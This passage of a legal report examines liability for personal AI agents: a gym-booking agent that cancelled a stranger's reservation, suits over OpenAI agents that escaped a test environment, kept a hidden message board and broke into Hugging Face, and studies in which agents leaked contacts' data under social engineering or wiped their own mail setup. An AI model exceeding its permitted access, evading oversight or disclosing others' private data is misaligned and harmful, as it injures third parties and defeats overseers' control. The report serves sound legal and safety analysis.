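In contract law, the user might ratify what the agent did by going to the play. But a crime requires intent at the time of the act, so going to the play can't make the user guilty of the earlier intrusion. Ratification wouldn't easily create tort liability either. American agency law lets a principal ratify a tort, but only if a legal agent committed it, and software can't commit a tort.

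The user's decision could still matter as evidence. A jury might infer that someone who went to the play without hesitation had wanted a seat by any means from the start. Using a ticket that the user knows was improperly obtained could also be a separate wrong, such as fraud. If the user gives the agent the same task the following week, they will find it much harder to claim they didn't know what it would do.

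### Applying the law to the gym

Andrew Bird was allowed to use the gym's booking system, but not to change another member's reservation, and the missing check on the server didn't give him that right. In American terms, the cancellation probably exceeded his authorised access. Under Australia's Code, a person causes an unauthorised change if their conduct substantially contributes to it, and Bird's request to the agent arguably did. It is less clear that the reservation was restricted data, since the server didn't restrict that command, but section 477.2 doesn't require the data to be restricted.

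A prosecutor would struggle to prove knowledge. The published messages indicate that Bird learned of the cancellation only when the agent told him, and that he then asked the agent to undo it. Even if he had told the agent to move him up, rather than just asking whether it could, that wouldn't show he knew it would remove a stranger. The prosecutor's case would be much stronger if the agent had explained its plan and he had replied "go ahead".

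Bird ended up one place higher on the waitlist. But he had tried to give the benefit back, so keeping it is weak evidence of what he had wanted.

The early bookings could be riskier for a user in his position, although they did less obvious harm. In one account, the agent only offered to make them. A user who accepts such an offer knows beforehand that the agent has found a way around the booking window. The remaining question is whether the user knows that this is unauthorised, rather than a feature the website doesn't display.

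The displaced member would gain little from these statutes even if someone had the necessary intent. Australia's Code gives victims no right to sue. Under the CFAA, the member would need to have suffered some loss and to show total losses of at least $5,000, perhaps by including the gym's costs of investigating and fixing the problem.

### The Hugging Face lawsuits

In July 2026, hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had trained the models, set up the agents and given them their tasks, so there was no customer to whom it could attribute the intrusion.

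The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) and the law firm Gerstein Harrow filed a suit against OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST alleges that OpenAI violated the CDAFA by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's computers, or causing access to them, without permission. LASST wants court orders to prevent further intrusions and isn't asking for damages. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit".

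Hugging Face hasn't joined the suit, so LASST has to show an injury of its own. It points to the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing regulators and the public. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar injury in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), though OpenAI can still dispute whether these hours qualify.

Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports LASST's argument that OpenAI "straightforwardly violated California law". LASST relies on AB 316 to stop OpenAI from blaming the agents, but it still has to prove what OpenAI knew because the CDAFA uses the word "knowingly". The complaint alleges that OpenAI took a compromised system offline on 5 July and resumed testing two days later, before the attack. This suggests that OpenAI had some warning. But Axios reported that the researchers had wiped the agents' improvised message board without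 realising that it existed.

California brought its own suit against OpenAI on 16 November, for public nuisance and misleading the public about its testing. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Such a pattern is better evidence that an attack was foreseeable than that OpenAI knew about this one. The state wants an injunction, repayment of profits and fines of $2,500 per violation (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the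 Hugging Face hack*).

Both suits are at an early stage. LASST's matters more for personal agents because it could establish whether a developer "knowingly" causes an intrusion by running agents that it knows tend to break out. If a court decides that it does, the owner of a system that a consumer's agent entered could try the same argument against that agent's developer. The developer would reply that the customer chose the task and, citing the Ninth Circuit, that the customer was the one who accessed the system, but California's courts don't have to follow the Ninth Circuit's reading of the CDAFA. Even a win for LASST wouldn't establish what a private user has to know to be liable.

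## Disclosure: how agents leak information about others, and the remedies in US law

An agent that leaks a secret has usually found it in a mailbox that its user let it read, so hacking law doesn't help the person exposed. That person has to rely on US privacy law, which protects people on a recorded call much better than people whose old emails an agent repeats.

### How a secret gets out without an attacker

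Suppose Priya emails her friend Tom in March to say she is having chemotherapy and hasn't told her employer. Tom's personal agent reads the message while sorting his mail, as he asked it to. It saves a note that Priya is in treatment until June, which is useful for planning Tom's dinners.

Saving notes like this is normal. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini keep memories from one conversation to the next, and *PersistBench* (2026) describes how such systems condense past exchanges into a profile of the user and add it to later conversations. OpenClaw does something similar with text files. According to Shapira and colleagues, it puts its user profile and instructions into the model's input at every turn, and the agent can search its other notes. Because the note is stored separately from Priya's email, deleting the email wouldn't delete it.

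In May, Tom asks the agent to tell his hiking club who is coming on the next trip. The agent finds its note and writes to the club, which includes Priya's manager, that Priya can't come because of her chemotherapy.

Nobody attacked the agent, and Tom would have been happy with everything it did except the last few words of the email. A model that adds helpful background will sometimes add too much. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) warns that training a model to be more helpful can make this worse. For example, a model might volunteer an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

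### Contextual integrity

In 2004 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed the theory of contextual integrity, which explains why the March email was fine and the May one wasn't. It holds that privacy is intact when information flows in line with the norms of the setting where people shared it (Goel and Gurevych, *Capable but Careless*, 2026). *PrivacyFlow* (2026) lists the five elements that describe a flow, and the table applies them to Priya.

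| Element | Email in March | Email in May |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sender | Priya | Tom's agent |
| Recipient | Tom | The hiking club, including her manager |
| Data subject (the person it concerns) | Priya | Priya |
| Type of information | Her treatment | Her treatment |
| Transmission principle (the terms of sharing) | In confidence, to a friend | To explain an absence |

The information is equally sensitive in both emails, but the sender, the recipients and the terms have changed. A filter that blocked all health information would have stopped the May email, but it would also have stopped the agent from telling Priya's sister, who drives her to hospital, when the next session is. A rule that let the agent send anything Tom may read would have allowed both.

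People often disagree about the norms, though. One of Priya's friends might think the whole club should know so that its members can help. Researchers who test agents can avoid this problem by choosing clear cases. For *AgentCIScope*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rate each disclosure from the points of view of someone very protective of privacy, a pragmatist and someone unconcerned about it. They kept only the items that the agent shouldn't share according to all three ratings. Courts can't select their cases like this, and no American court has to apply Nissenbaum's theory. The theory explains what Priya lost, but she needs a recognised legal claim to sue over it.

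### What the agents disclosed in *Agents of Chaos*

*Agents of Chaos*, published in February 2026, describes a two-week experiment with six OpenClaw agents. Each agent had an email account and was on Discord, a group-chat service, where its owner (the study's word for the user) and other people could write to it. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and two on Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the gym case. The researchers did not restrict the agents' use of tools.

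Shapira and colleagues described eleven case studies of failures, which also cover wasted computing resources, impersonation of an agent's owner and libel that spread among agents. They also described five attempts in which the agents did better, including one where an agent refused to help fake an email's sender. The first three case studies are the most relevant to leaks.

In one of them, the researchers created an agent called Jarvis for a fictional owner, Danny, and planted his Social Security number, bank account number and medical details in ordinary emails. A researcher who wasn't the owner then wrote to Jarvis about a made-up project with an urgent deadline. Jarvis refused a direct request for the Social Security number but sent everything, including the number, when the researcher asked for the full email. It had first listed six emails. When asked to check again, it listed 18, one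 of which contained a personal secret about Natalie, a contact who, unlike Danny, had not chosen to use an agent.

Another agent, Ash, gave a non-owner a file listing the senders and subject lines of 124 emails after he claimed to be short of time. When he asked for the text of the messages, Ash sent him nine that had nothing to do with him. An agent called Doug refused to arrange a stranger's meeting with its owner, but gave away the owner's private email address while refusing.

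Ash also handled a secret badly when nobody was trying to extract it. Natalie had emailed it a fictional password and asked it to keep the password secret. Ash revealed that the secret existed, and when she asked it to delete the email, it wiped its own mail setup instead, leaving the email on the server. The next day, its owner asked for a post summarising the day before, and Ash published a long account on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The post publicly disclosed that the password existed, though not the password itself.

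The agents did most of what strangers asked, even when a request had no clear purpose, as long as it didn't look harmful. So how someone phrased a request mattered more than whether they had a right to the information.

The study wasn't meant to estimate failure rates, so it can't show how often this happens, though one counterexample is enough to show that a weakness exists. It tested six agents on an early, buggy version of OpenClaw, with twenty experts trying to make them fail. Both large email disclosures came from agents running on Kimi K2.5, so they are weak evidence about other models. The people who got the emails also lied to get them, which makes those cases close to hijacking. The study has less evidence about leaks like Priya's, which can happen without anyone lying.

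### Tests of how often agents leak

Goel and Gurevych tested for this kind of leak by giving 15 agents the contents of a person's apps, an everyday request and a recipient, then checking whether each agent's message included items it should have left out. Across 117 scenarios, the agents leaked 67.9% of the time on average, and 12 of the 15 leaked in more than half. Gemini 3.1 Pro included what the task needed in 96.6% of scenarios but leaked in 98.3%. Claude Opus 4.7 included what was needed in 81.2% and leaked in 13.7%, so an agent can be useful without leaking in nearly every scenario. However, most of the leaked items were about the user, not other people.

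Guo and colleagues provide newer figures that also cover other people's data. In their main example, a recruiter's agent sends a hiring manager an update on an applicant and includes a sensitive background-check record the manager didn't need. They tested 12 combinations of model and surrounding software on 936 tasks, using simulated versions of Gmail, Slack, WhatsApp and other services.

| Agent | Tasks with a leak, one run | Tasks with a leak in any of five runs |
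| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenClaw | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 in OpenClaw | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| Kimi K3 in OpenClaw | 88.4% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent software | 94.4% | 98.2% |

These rates don't measure how often agents leak in ordinary use, because Guo and colleagues wrote instructions designed to encourage oversharing and kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked. Goel and Gurevych also searched for scenarios that cause leaks, and they treat their rates as a ranking of agents. The comparisons are more reliable than the percentages. The same Claude model leaked on about a third more tasks in OpenClaw than in Claude Code, which suggests that whoever builds the surrounding software shares some responsibility with the model developer. The last column also matters to anyone who gives an agent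 the same job every week.

Memory gives an agent more to leak. In *It Takes Two* (2026), a small model had wrongly revealed about 26% of the personal facts in its memory after 48 tasks. Models may also have trouble identifying whom data concerns. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models with questions about data such as group photos and contact lists. Six recognised more than 90% of the time that the data belonged to several people, but seven scored below 74% at identifying the other people involved. These were older models answering questions, so an agent carrying out tasks might do better or worse.

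Developers can reduce the problem fairly easily. Goel and Gurevych tried three simple interventions, which cut leakage by 33 to 36 percentage points and also made the agents more useful. In a negligence case, Priya could use such results to show that a supplier had left out an easy precaution, but negligence law rarely compensates for distress.

### Suing over a leaked secret

**Public disclosure of private facts** is the tort that sounds closest to Priya's problem. Most states recognise it, and the American Law Institute set out the usual requirements in 1977. The defendant must have given publicity to a fact about someone's private life, and the disclosure must be highly offensive to a reasonable person and of no legitimate concern to the public.

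Publicity would be the hard element for Priya to prove. It normally means telling the public at large, or so many people that the fact is practically certain to become public, and an email to fifteen hikers probably isn't enough. Some courts relax this requirement when the victim has a special relationship with a small audience. In *Miller v. Motorola* (1990), an Illinois appeals court let a woman sue after her employer's nurse allegedly told co-workers about her mastectomy. Priya could argue that a club that includes her manager is a similar audience. She wouldn't need the exception if the agent had put her diagnosis on a public website.

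She also needs a defendant who disclosed the fact. Courts often require the disclosure to be intentional, and Tom didn't know what the email said. His position would be much worse if he had read the draft and approved it.

**Intrusion upon seclusion** does not require publicity. It covers people who intentionally pry into someone's private affairs in a highly offensive way, for example by opening their letters. Priya sent the email to Tom, so neither he nor software acting with his permission pried by reading it. The tort would fit a stranger who tricked an agent into handing over other people's mail, though the victims would have to find him to sue.

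State privacy statutes mostly regulate businesses, so Tom is unlikely to be liable under them. California's Consumer Privacy Act applies to companies above a certain size, and individuals can sue under it only over certain data breaches caused by poor security. Someone whose medical details a company's agent sent to the wrong person could argue that this was such a breach, but legislators had stolen databases in mind. Most other states with general privacy laws leave enforcement to state officials. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act is an important exception because it lets people sue companies that collect voiceprints or face scans without written consent, with damages of at least $1,000 for a careless violation.

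Even when suing under a suitable statute, a claimant in federal court must show a concrete injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible terrorists or criminals. The Supreme Court let only 1,853 recover damages, because the agency hadn't sent the others' files to anyone. By that reasoning, Priya suffers a concrete injury when the agent sends the email, but probably not when it only stores the note.

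Whether a court finds an injury also depends on the kind of information disclosed. In *Popa v. Microsoft* (2025), the Ninth Circuit found that tracking a woman's visit to a pet-supply website caused her no concrete injury. According to *Wiretapping Suit Meets Triple Defeat* (Lia, 2026), courts have since continued to require the disclosure of "highly offensive" information. This makes it harder for most contacts to sue, because agents most often leak the kind of information that courts are least likely to take seriously. In tests by Guo and colleagues, agents leaked 84.7% of personal preferences and 76.5% of booking details, compared with 29.4% of Social Security numbers and 17.1% of credit-card details.

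A claimant must also know what the software did. In *Thele v. Google*, people sued over Gemini's access to their Gmail, chats and video calls. The court dismissed the case in July 2026 but let the plaintiffs amend their complaint, which they have since done. Bleicher and Landis (2026), in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply*, explain that the plaintiffs hadn't identified any personal information that Gemini actually accessed. They also couldn't seek an injunction, because they could turn the features off themselves. Someone who writes to a Gmail user can't turn those features off, so the second reason wouldn't apply to them, but they would find it even harder to learn what Gemini had read.

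### Recording people who didn't agree

Wiretap law avoids some of these problems because it protects a conversation even if no one repeats it. It also sets fixed damages, so a plaintiff doesn't have to put a dollar value on lost privacy.

The main test so far is *Brewer v. Otter.ai* (2025), a lawsuit over Otter's AI notetaker, which joins video meetings as a participant and transcribes what everyone says. Justin Brewer, who had no Otter account, was in a Zoom meeting in February 2025 where someone else used the tool. His complaint alleges that Otter kept the conversation and used it to train its speech-recognition models.

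According to the complaint, if the meeting's host isn't an Otter customer, the notetaker asks only the host for permission. If the host is a customer who has linked a calendar or meeting account, it may join without asking anybody. Otter can email participants a warning beforehand, but the customer has to turn that setting on. Otter's privacy policy leaves it to customers to get permission from the other people they record. The complaint says that a rival, Read AI, lets any participant stop the recording, so a safer design exists.

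Whose consent is needed depends on the law:

- **The federal Wiretap Act** generally allows a recording if one party to the conversation consents. The Otter customer is a party, so that person's consent would normally be enough.
- **California's Invasion of Privacy Act** requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation. It also prohibits outsiders from reading or learning the contents of a communication in transit without everyone's consent.

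The federal rule has an exception for recordings made "for the purpose of committing any criminal or tortious act". The classic example is someone who records their own call in order to blackmail the other person. Brewer argues that Otter intercepts meetings in order to misuse what people say, and that this misuse is a separate tort. Courts disagree about how broadly the exception applies. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Courts Expand ECPA Wiretapping Liability Through Crime-Tort Exception* describes two California cases in which a judge applied it to data brokers that tracked people online. Inside Class Actions' *Court Dismisses Federal Wiretap Claim Premised on Crime-Tort Exception* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Washington read it more narrowly in March 2026, requiring plausible allegations that the defendant intercepted the communications specifically to commit a separate wrong. The narrow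 reading seems closer to the statute's words, since a company that wants training data isn't usually recording people in order to commit a tort.

Otter's main defence is that it works for its customer. The maker of a tape recorder isn't eavesdropping when Tom records a call with it, but it would look a lot like an eavesdropper if it also kept a copy of the tape for its own use. Judges in AI cases disagree over whether a company must actually use the conversation to count as an eavesdropper, or whether being able to use it is enough. In *Taylor v. ConverseNow* (2025), a case about a voice assistant that takes pizza orders, Judge Susan Illston considered what the company was capable of doing with the calls, according to Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025). Holland & Knight (2026) found that decisions have gone both ways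 and that there is no clear rule yet.

On 13 August 2026, Judge Eumi K. Lee allowed the core claims in the Otter case to proceed: the federal wiretap claim, the main California claim and the Illinois voiceprint claims. MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026) reports that she found a plausible injury in the recording, transcription and retention of private conversations without consent. Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) explains that the allegations about Otter's own commercial use of the data persuaded her that it might be a third-party eavesdropper.

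Judge Lee dismissed the computer-hacking claims because the plaintiffs hadn't alleged the right kind of loss. She also dismissed most of the invasion-of-privacy claims. According to O'Connell's *Your AI Notetaker Just Became A Liability*, only a plaintiff who described a call with a medical provider could keep that claim, and calling a conversation "sensitive" wasn't enough. The plaintiffs may revise most of the dismissed claims. The case is still a proposed class action at an early stage, and the judge hasn't decided whether Otter broke the law.

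O'Connell puts the fixed damages at up to $10,000 or more under the federal Act and $5,000 per violation in California. Four Californians on one unlawfully recorded call could therefore claim a total of $20,000, even if the transcript never left Otter's servers. Priya might get nothing, even though her manager now knows about her cancer.

### How far the wiretap claims reach

Plaintiffs are bringing similar suits over tools that people can't see. Granola's notetaker captures sound directly from the user's computer, so no extra participant appears in the meeting. The complaint in *Chamberlain v. Granola* alleges that the company advertises this as a feature. Bleicher and Landis report that Granola can notify people through chat messages and watermarks, but only if the customer enables them. In a suit over Meta's AI glasses, the plaintiffs have added claims for bystanders who never agreed to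 appear in the recordings, according to Law360's *Meta AI Glasses Privacy Suit Expands To Add Bystander Class*.

A personal agent that listens to its user's calls raises the same issue. If the company that provides the agent keeps the conversations to improve its models, the other people on the call have a plausible claim against it under the Otter ruling. If the user runs OpenClaw with a model on their own computer, there may be no such company, and the user is then the only likely defendant. In California, the user needs everyone's consent to record a confidential call, but in most states the user's own consent is enough.

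None of this helps much with old emails. In *Konop v. Hawaiian Airlines* (2002), the Ninth Circuit held that the federal Wiretap Act covers only messages acquired during transmission. Priya's email was already in Tom's mailbox, and the federal Stored Communications Act lets him authorise others to read messages sent to him. A claim that the agent's supplier read the email on its way in would depend on what "in transit" means, and California courts disagree about that. In a case about website data sent to Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria interpreted the words narrowly and complained that the statute was "badly drafted", according to Perkins Coie's *Court Grants Summary Judgment*. He rejected the argument that intercepting data to analyse it later counts as trying to learn its contents in transit. A supplier whose agent sorts the mail after it arrives would have an even easier defence.

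## Data controller and household exemption: contacts' data in EU and UK law

If Priya and Tom lived in Munich or Manchester, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would protect information about Priya, including in old emails. The GDPR has applied across the EU since 2018, and the UK kept a very similar version after Brexit. Unlike the American tort, it doesn't require wide publicity, and it allows compensation for distress. But it doesn't apply to private people managing their own affairs, so Priya's claim depends on whether a company is responsible for what Tom's agent did.

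### Controllers and processors

**Personal data** means any information relating to an identifiable living person. Priya's diagnosis and the agent's note that she is in treatment until June are both personal data. **Processing** means doing almost anything with such data, including reading, storing, sending or deleting it.

A **controller** decides why and how to process personal data, and **joint controllers** make those decisions together. A **processor** handles data for a controller, on its instructions, as a company that hosts a law firm's email does. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), says in its *Generative AI fifth call for evidence* that these roles depend on who has real influence over the processing, which a contract doesn't necessarily settle. The company behind an agent therefore can't become a processor just by saying so in its terms.

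The label matters to Priya because a controller needs a legal reason to use her data, must tell her about it and must answer her requests, while a processor mainly has to keep the data secure and follow the controller's instructions.

### When a private person is exempt

The GDPR doesn't apply to a private individual's "purely personal or household activity". People lose this exemption if they use personal data for professional or commercial purposes or make it public, as the Irish Data Protection Commission's *What is the household exemption?* explains.

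The EU's Court of Justice set the limits of the household exemption in two cases. Bodil Lindqvist, a volunteer in a Swedish parish, made a website about herself and her colleagues, which mentioned that one colleague had hurt her foot and was working half-time. In *Lindqvist* (2003) the Court held that the exemption doesn't cover publishing on the internet to an indefinite number of people, even without a commercial aim.

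František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner, put a camera under his roof after repeated attacks on his family and house. The camera also filmed the footpath and the front door opposite, and its footage helped the police identify two suspects. In *Ryneš* (2014), the Court held that filming a public space, even partly, isn't a purely personal activity, so he had to follow data protection rules. This didn't make the camera illegal, because he might have had a good enough reason for it. The Court also confirmed that private correspondence and address books are exempt, even when they concern other people's private lives.

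British courts still follow both decisions. Syrenis, a privacy-software company, describes an English dispute between two men, Harrison and Cameron, in which the exemption did not apply because Cameron's use of the data was partly related to his work.

Under this case law, Tom is exempt when his agent sorts his private mail. He is probably also exempt for the email to the hiking club, because fifteen people are not an indefinite number.

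If Tom instead asks the agent to write a weekly post for his public blog, and a post mentions Priya's chemotherapy, he becomes a controller because he decided to publish, even though he wrote none of it. It is harder to say that he decided anything if the agent starts the blog on its own initiative. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, made the same distinction between public and private sharing in an October 2026 statement on smart glasses. According to Europrivacy (2026), someone who shares a recording on a public account is a controller, but someone who films friends for private use isn't.

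Now suppose Tom is a freelance translator and his clients write to the same mailbox. He is a controller for their letters and has the duties of any small business, including having a proper contract with whoever processes the letters for him. An agent with a single memory makes his position worse, because it may mix notes about clients with notes about friends. *Cuidado con lo que le confías*, a guide for private users from Spain's data-protection authority, the AEPD, recommends separate accounts or profiles for personal, family and professional use.

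### Why the company can be bound when Tom isn't

The exemption covers only individuals, so a company can't claim it. Under Recital 18, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the GDPR, the law still applies to controllers and processors that "provide the means" for personal or household activities. Recitals don't create duties by themselves, but judges use them to interpret the GDPR's binding rules. The smart-glasses statement applies the same principle to the manufacturer and the provider of a linked app, neither of which can transfer its obligations to the wearer.

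However, recital 18 doesn't settle whether the company is a controller or a processor. If it is only Tom's processor, Tom is the sole controller, and the GDPR doesn't apply to him. The company would still have to keep his mail secure, but nobody would have to justify reading Priya's message, tell her about it or delete the note when she asks. If the company is a controller, it has to do all three.

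### Services that reached people through someone else

Courts and regulators faced a similar problem with websites and social networks long before personal agents existed.

The German clothes shop Fashion ID put Facebook's "Like" button on its website. The button sent visitors' data to Facebook whether or not they clicked it or had a Facebook account. In *Fashion ID* (2019), the Court of Justice held that the shop and Facebook were joint controllers for collecting and sending the data, because the shop had chosen to embed the button and both companies benefited. But the shop wasn't responsible for what Facebook did with the data afterwards. The Court looked at each operation separately. The same approach suits an agent that reads, stores and sends contacts' data.

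The social network Twoo let its members import their address books and invite the people in them. In 2020 the Belgian data-protection authority fined its operator €50,000. It found that members couldn't consent on their contacts' behalf, and that Twoo needed consent from contacts who hadn't joined to keep their details. The authority was more willing to accept a brief check of the address book for existing members if the service then deleted everything else, a method known as "compare and forget".

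Facebook's Friend Finder also imported new members' address books and emailed invitations to people who weren't on Facebook. In 2016 Germany's Federal Court of Justice treated those emails as Facebook's own unsolicited advertising, even though a member had triggered them. The ruling suggests that a company can be responsible for messages its product sends in a user's name, but it was about unfair competition and doesn't decide who is a controller.

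Companies that offer agents can object that Twoo and Facebook wanted the address books for their own growth, whereas an agent reads Priya's email to help Tom. The objection is good as long as the company uses the email for nothing else. The Court of Justice weakened it somewhat in December 2025 with its decision in *Russmedia*. Somebody had posted a false advertisement for a woman's sexual services on a Romanian marketplace. The Court held that the marketplace was a controller of her data because it published advertisements for its own commercial purposes, and that it should have checked sensitive advertisements before they appeared.

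### Who controls each step

Suppose Tom's agent is hosted, meaning it runs on the servers of the company that offers it. The ICO says a controller decides things like the type and source of the data, while a processor may choose technical details such as hardware. Applying this distinction step by step gives roughly these results.

| Step | Who decides why and how | The company's likely role |
| --- | --- | --- |
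| Sorting Tom's mail | Tom chooses the task and the mailbox | Processor, or joint controller |
| Saving Priya's diagnosis | The company designed the memory and what goes into it | Controller, perhaps jointly with Tom |
| Emailing the club | Tom chose the purpose and recipients, and the agent chose the content | Disputed |
| Training a model on the mail | The company | Sole controller |

The regulators don't fully agree about the first and third steps. The AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), a guide for organisations, treats the provider of a hosted agent as a processor for the organisation that uses it. In its consultation text, the ICO considers joint control more likely when a business uses a closed model, since the business often can't understand or change how the model handles data. The ICO's reasoning fits consumers better, because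 a company can negotiate what an agent stores about its customers, while Tom probably didn't know that his agent had saved a note about Priya's treatment.

The model developer is often the same company. If it isn't, it may be a processor that returns text on request, or a joint controller if it helps decide how the agent uses people's data. The ICO also argues that a developer's early decisions can partly determine how others later process data. This is a weaker reason to hold the developer responsible for Priya's data in particular, since building a general capacity to summarise text isn't a decision to summarise her email. But if the developer keeps her email for further training, it is a controller for that use because the purpose is its own.

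Some scholars would also treat the user as a controller. Van Mil (2022) concludes that people who use Google Assistant are probably joint controllers, with Google and third-party app developers, for at least the collection of other people's data. This would matter to Tom only where the household exemption does not cover him.

### What regulators say about agents

The most important statement so far is from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many of the largest technology companies for the whole EU. Its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (4 December 2026) points out that people who write to an agent's user are unlikely to know that the agent may read their messages. Several companies that had planned to train models on private messages their agents could reach have now committed not to. The Commission calls such training "a serious intrusion"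 that doesn't comply with the GDPR.

That helps contacts, who had little chance of stopping the training themselves. OpenAI turned on model training by default for ordinary customers when it launched its ChatGPT agent, according to Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy*. But the Irish statement covers only training. The Commission is still assessing other issues with agents, so it hasn't decided whether a company may let an agent read or remember what contacts write.

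The AEPD's guide for organisations leaves out domestic use. Its guide for private users, which Europa Press' *AEPD insta a no dar autorizaciones permanentes a agentes de IA* (2026) reported on 27 October, partly covers it. This guide reminds users that their friends and relatives never chose to deal with the AI, and that a user's permission doesn't allow unrestricted use of other people's information. It also warns that users may be responsible for actions they have allowed an agent to take, but doesn't explain how this fits with the household exemption.

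The UK's ICO published a report on agentic AI in January 2026. The new risks it lists include unclear controller and processor roles and the amount of personal information that assistants bring together in one place. The ICO also says that "AI agency does not mean the removal of human, and therefore organisational, responsibility" (quoted in Lewis Silkin, *ICO tech futures report agentic AI*, 2026). The report isn't formal guidance (Inside Global Tech, *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection*, 2026).

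The EDPB's closest parallel to personal agents is its statement on smart glasses. In its annual report, the EDPB (2026) also promised joint guidelines with the European Commission on how the AI Act and data-protection law fit together. *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Council of Europe, a separate human-rights organisation with 46 member countries, has drafted privacy guidelines that cover agents and chatbot memory, and planned to adopt them in November.

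### An agent on the user's own computer

Suppose Tom runs OpenClaw on his laptop with a downloaded model, so nothing leaves the machine except the emails he asks the agent to send. The volunteers who wrote OpenClaw and the company that trained the model never receive Priya's data, so they are neither controllers nor processors of it, and recital 18 doesn't apply to them. Tom is covered by the household exemption, so nobody has broken the GDPR if the agent tells the hiking club about her chemotherapy.

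The AEPD recommends agents that process data on the user's own device. This is good advice because fewer organisations then see the data, but it also leaves contacts with fewer people to claim from. They would have to rely on other national laws to claim against the user, such as the English tort of misuse of private information. That tort doesn't require disclosure to the public, though Tom would argue that he hadn't misused anything himself.

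Many home-made agents, including Andrew Bird's, fall between these two arrangements. If the software sends Priya's email to a model on a company's servers, that company is processing her data and must at least keep it secure.

### What a contact can demand

A controller needs one of six lawful bases to process personal data. Priya hasn't consented, and a company shouldn't assume that Tom asked for her consent. In October 2026 Norway's regulator fined the advertising company Xandr €8.6 million after it relied on invalid consent that the dating app Grindr had collected. According to Europrivacy, the regulator held that each joint controller must check for itself that the consent is valid.

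The company would probably rely on legitimate interests instead. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a consultation draft, the controller or someone else must have a legitimate interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the interests of the person whose data is processed must not outweigh it. Sorting mail has a good chance of passing, since people expect recipients to use spam filters and search tools, but keeping notes about friends for months is harder to justify.

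Health data are harder still, because the GDPR prohibits processing them without a special exception, and legitimate interests isn't one. Read literally, this would stop a controller's agent from opening almost any mailbox, since people often write to each other about illness. The Court of Justice faced a similar problem with search engines in *GC v CNIL* (2019), and applied the prohibition only within the operator's powers and capabilities, mainly when somebody asks for a link to be removed. Judges could extend this reasoning to an agent that reads an unexpected diagnosis. The reasoning would be a weak defence if the agent saved the diagnosis and sent it to fifteen people, because a company can design its agent not to do that.

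**Erasure.** Priya can ask a controller to delete the note. The AEPD's guide for organisations says that agents' memories and logs must let people exercise such rights, and that they may hold information about people who should never have been in them. She can't make Tom delete her original email, because his private correspondence is exempt. Deletion is much less useful after training, and the AEPD warns that data can be difficult to remove once a company has used them to develop a model.

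**Security.** Controllers and processors must protect personal data from accidental loss and alteration as well as from leaks. If the gym had been in Europe, the displaced member would have had a claim, because the reservation was personal data and the server let a stranger delete it. The claim could have been against the gym, or against the booking-software maker if it had failed in its own duties, although the damages for missing a class would be tiny.

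### Telling every contact

A controller that gets a person's data from someone else must normally inform that person within a month. Companies can reasonably object that this is impracticable for agents. If one million users each have 500 correspondents (an invented but modest figure), the company would have to send 500 million notices, more than the population of the EU. Many people would receive dozens. Each notice would also reveal that a particular friend uses an AI agent, which the friend might not want known. After the Friend Finder ruling, a notice that also promoted the service could be unlawful advertising.

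Under the GDPR, a controller doesn't have to inform people individually if doing so is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Under the EDPB's draft, this exception can apply to companies that scrape the web. A controller that relies on it must protect people in other ways, for example by publishing the information, and must still meet its other duties.

An agent's provider has a weaker excuse than a scraper for not notifying the people whose data it processes, because it usually has their email addresses. In 2019 Poland's regulator fined the data company Bisnode about €220,000 for failing to notify millions of business owners whose details it had taken from public registers. Bisnode had argued that posting letters would cost too much. A court later made the regulator reconsider the fine. Bisnode did notify roughly 90,000 people by email, and more than 12,000 of them objected to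 the processing.

The objection is convincing for mail that an agent reads and forgets, much as "compare and forget" was acceptable for address books. It is much less convincing for lasting notes about a contact, especially about their health. A company that finds it too burdensome to notify those people could stop saving the notes. It could also add a link in the emails its agent sends to a page where contacts can ask what the company holds about them. The link would be very easy to add, although it wouldn't reach people who write to Tom and never get a reply.

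### One leak, from complaint to payment

Suppose Priya and Tom live in Germany and a provider hosts Tom's agent. Priya's manager reads the email to the hiking club and takes her off a project that would have earned her a €2,000 bonus. She sleeps badly for weeks and leaves the club.

She first asks the company for a copy of her data, which it normally has to provide within a month. Tom confirms which account is his, so the company will struggle to claim it can't find her. The records show that the agent saved her diagnosis in March and used the note in May.

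She can then complain free of charge to a data-protection authority, which can investigate, order the company to delete the note, and impose a fine. Fines can be large even when only one person was affected. Europrivacy reports that Italy's regulator fined the bank BBVA more than €5.5 million over one customer who kept receiving advertisements.

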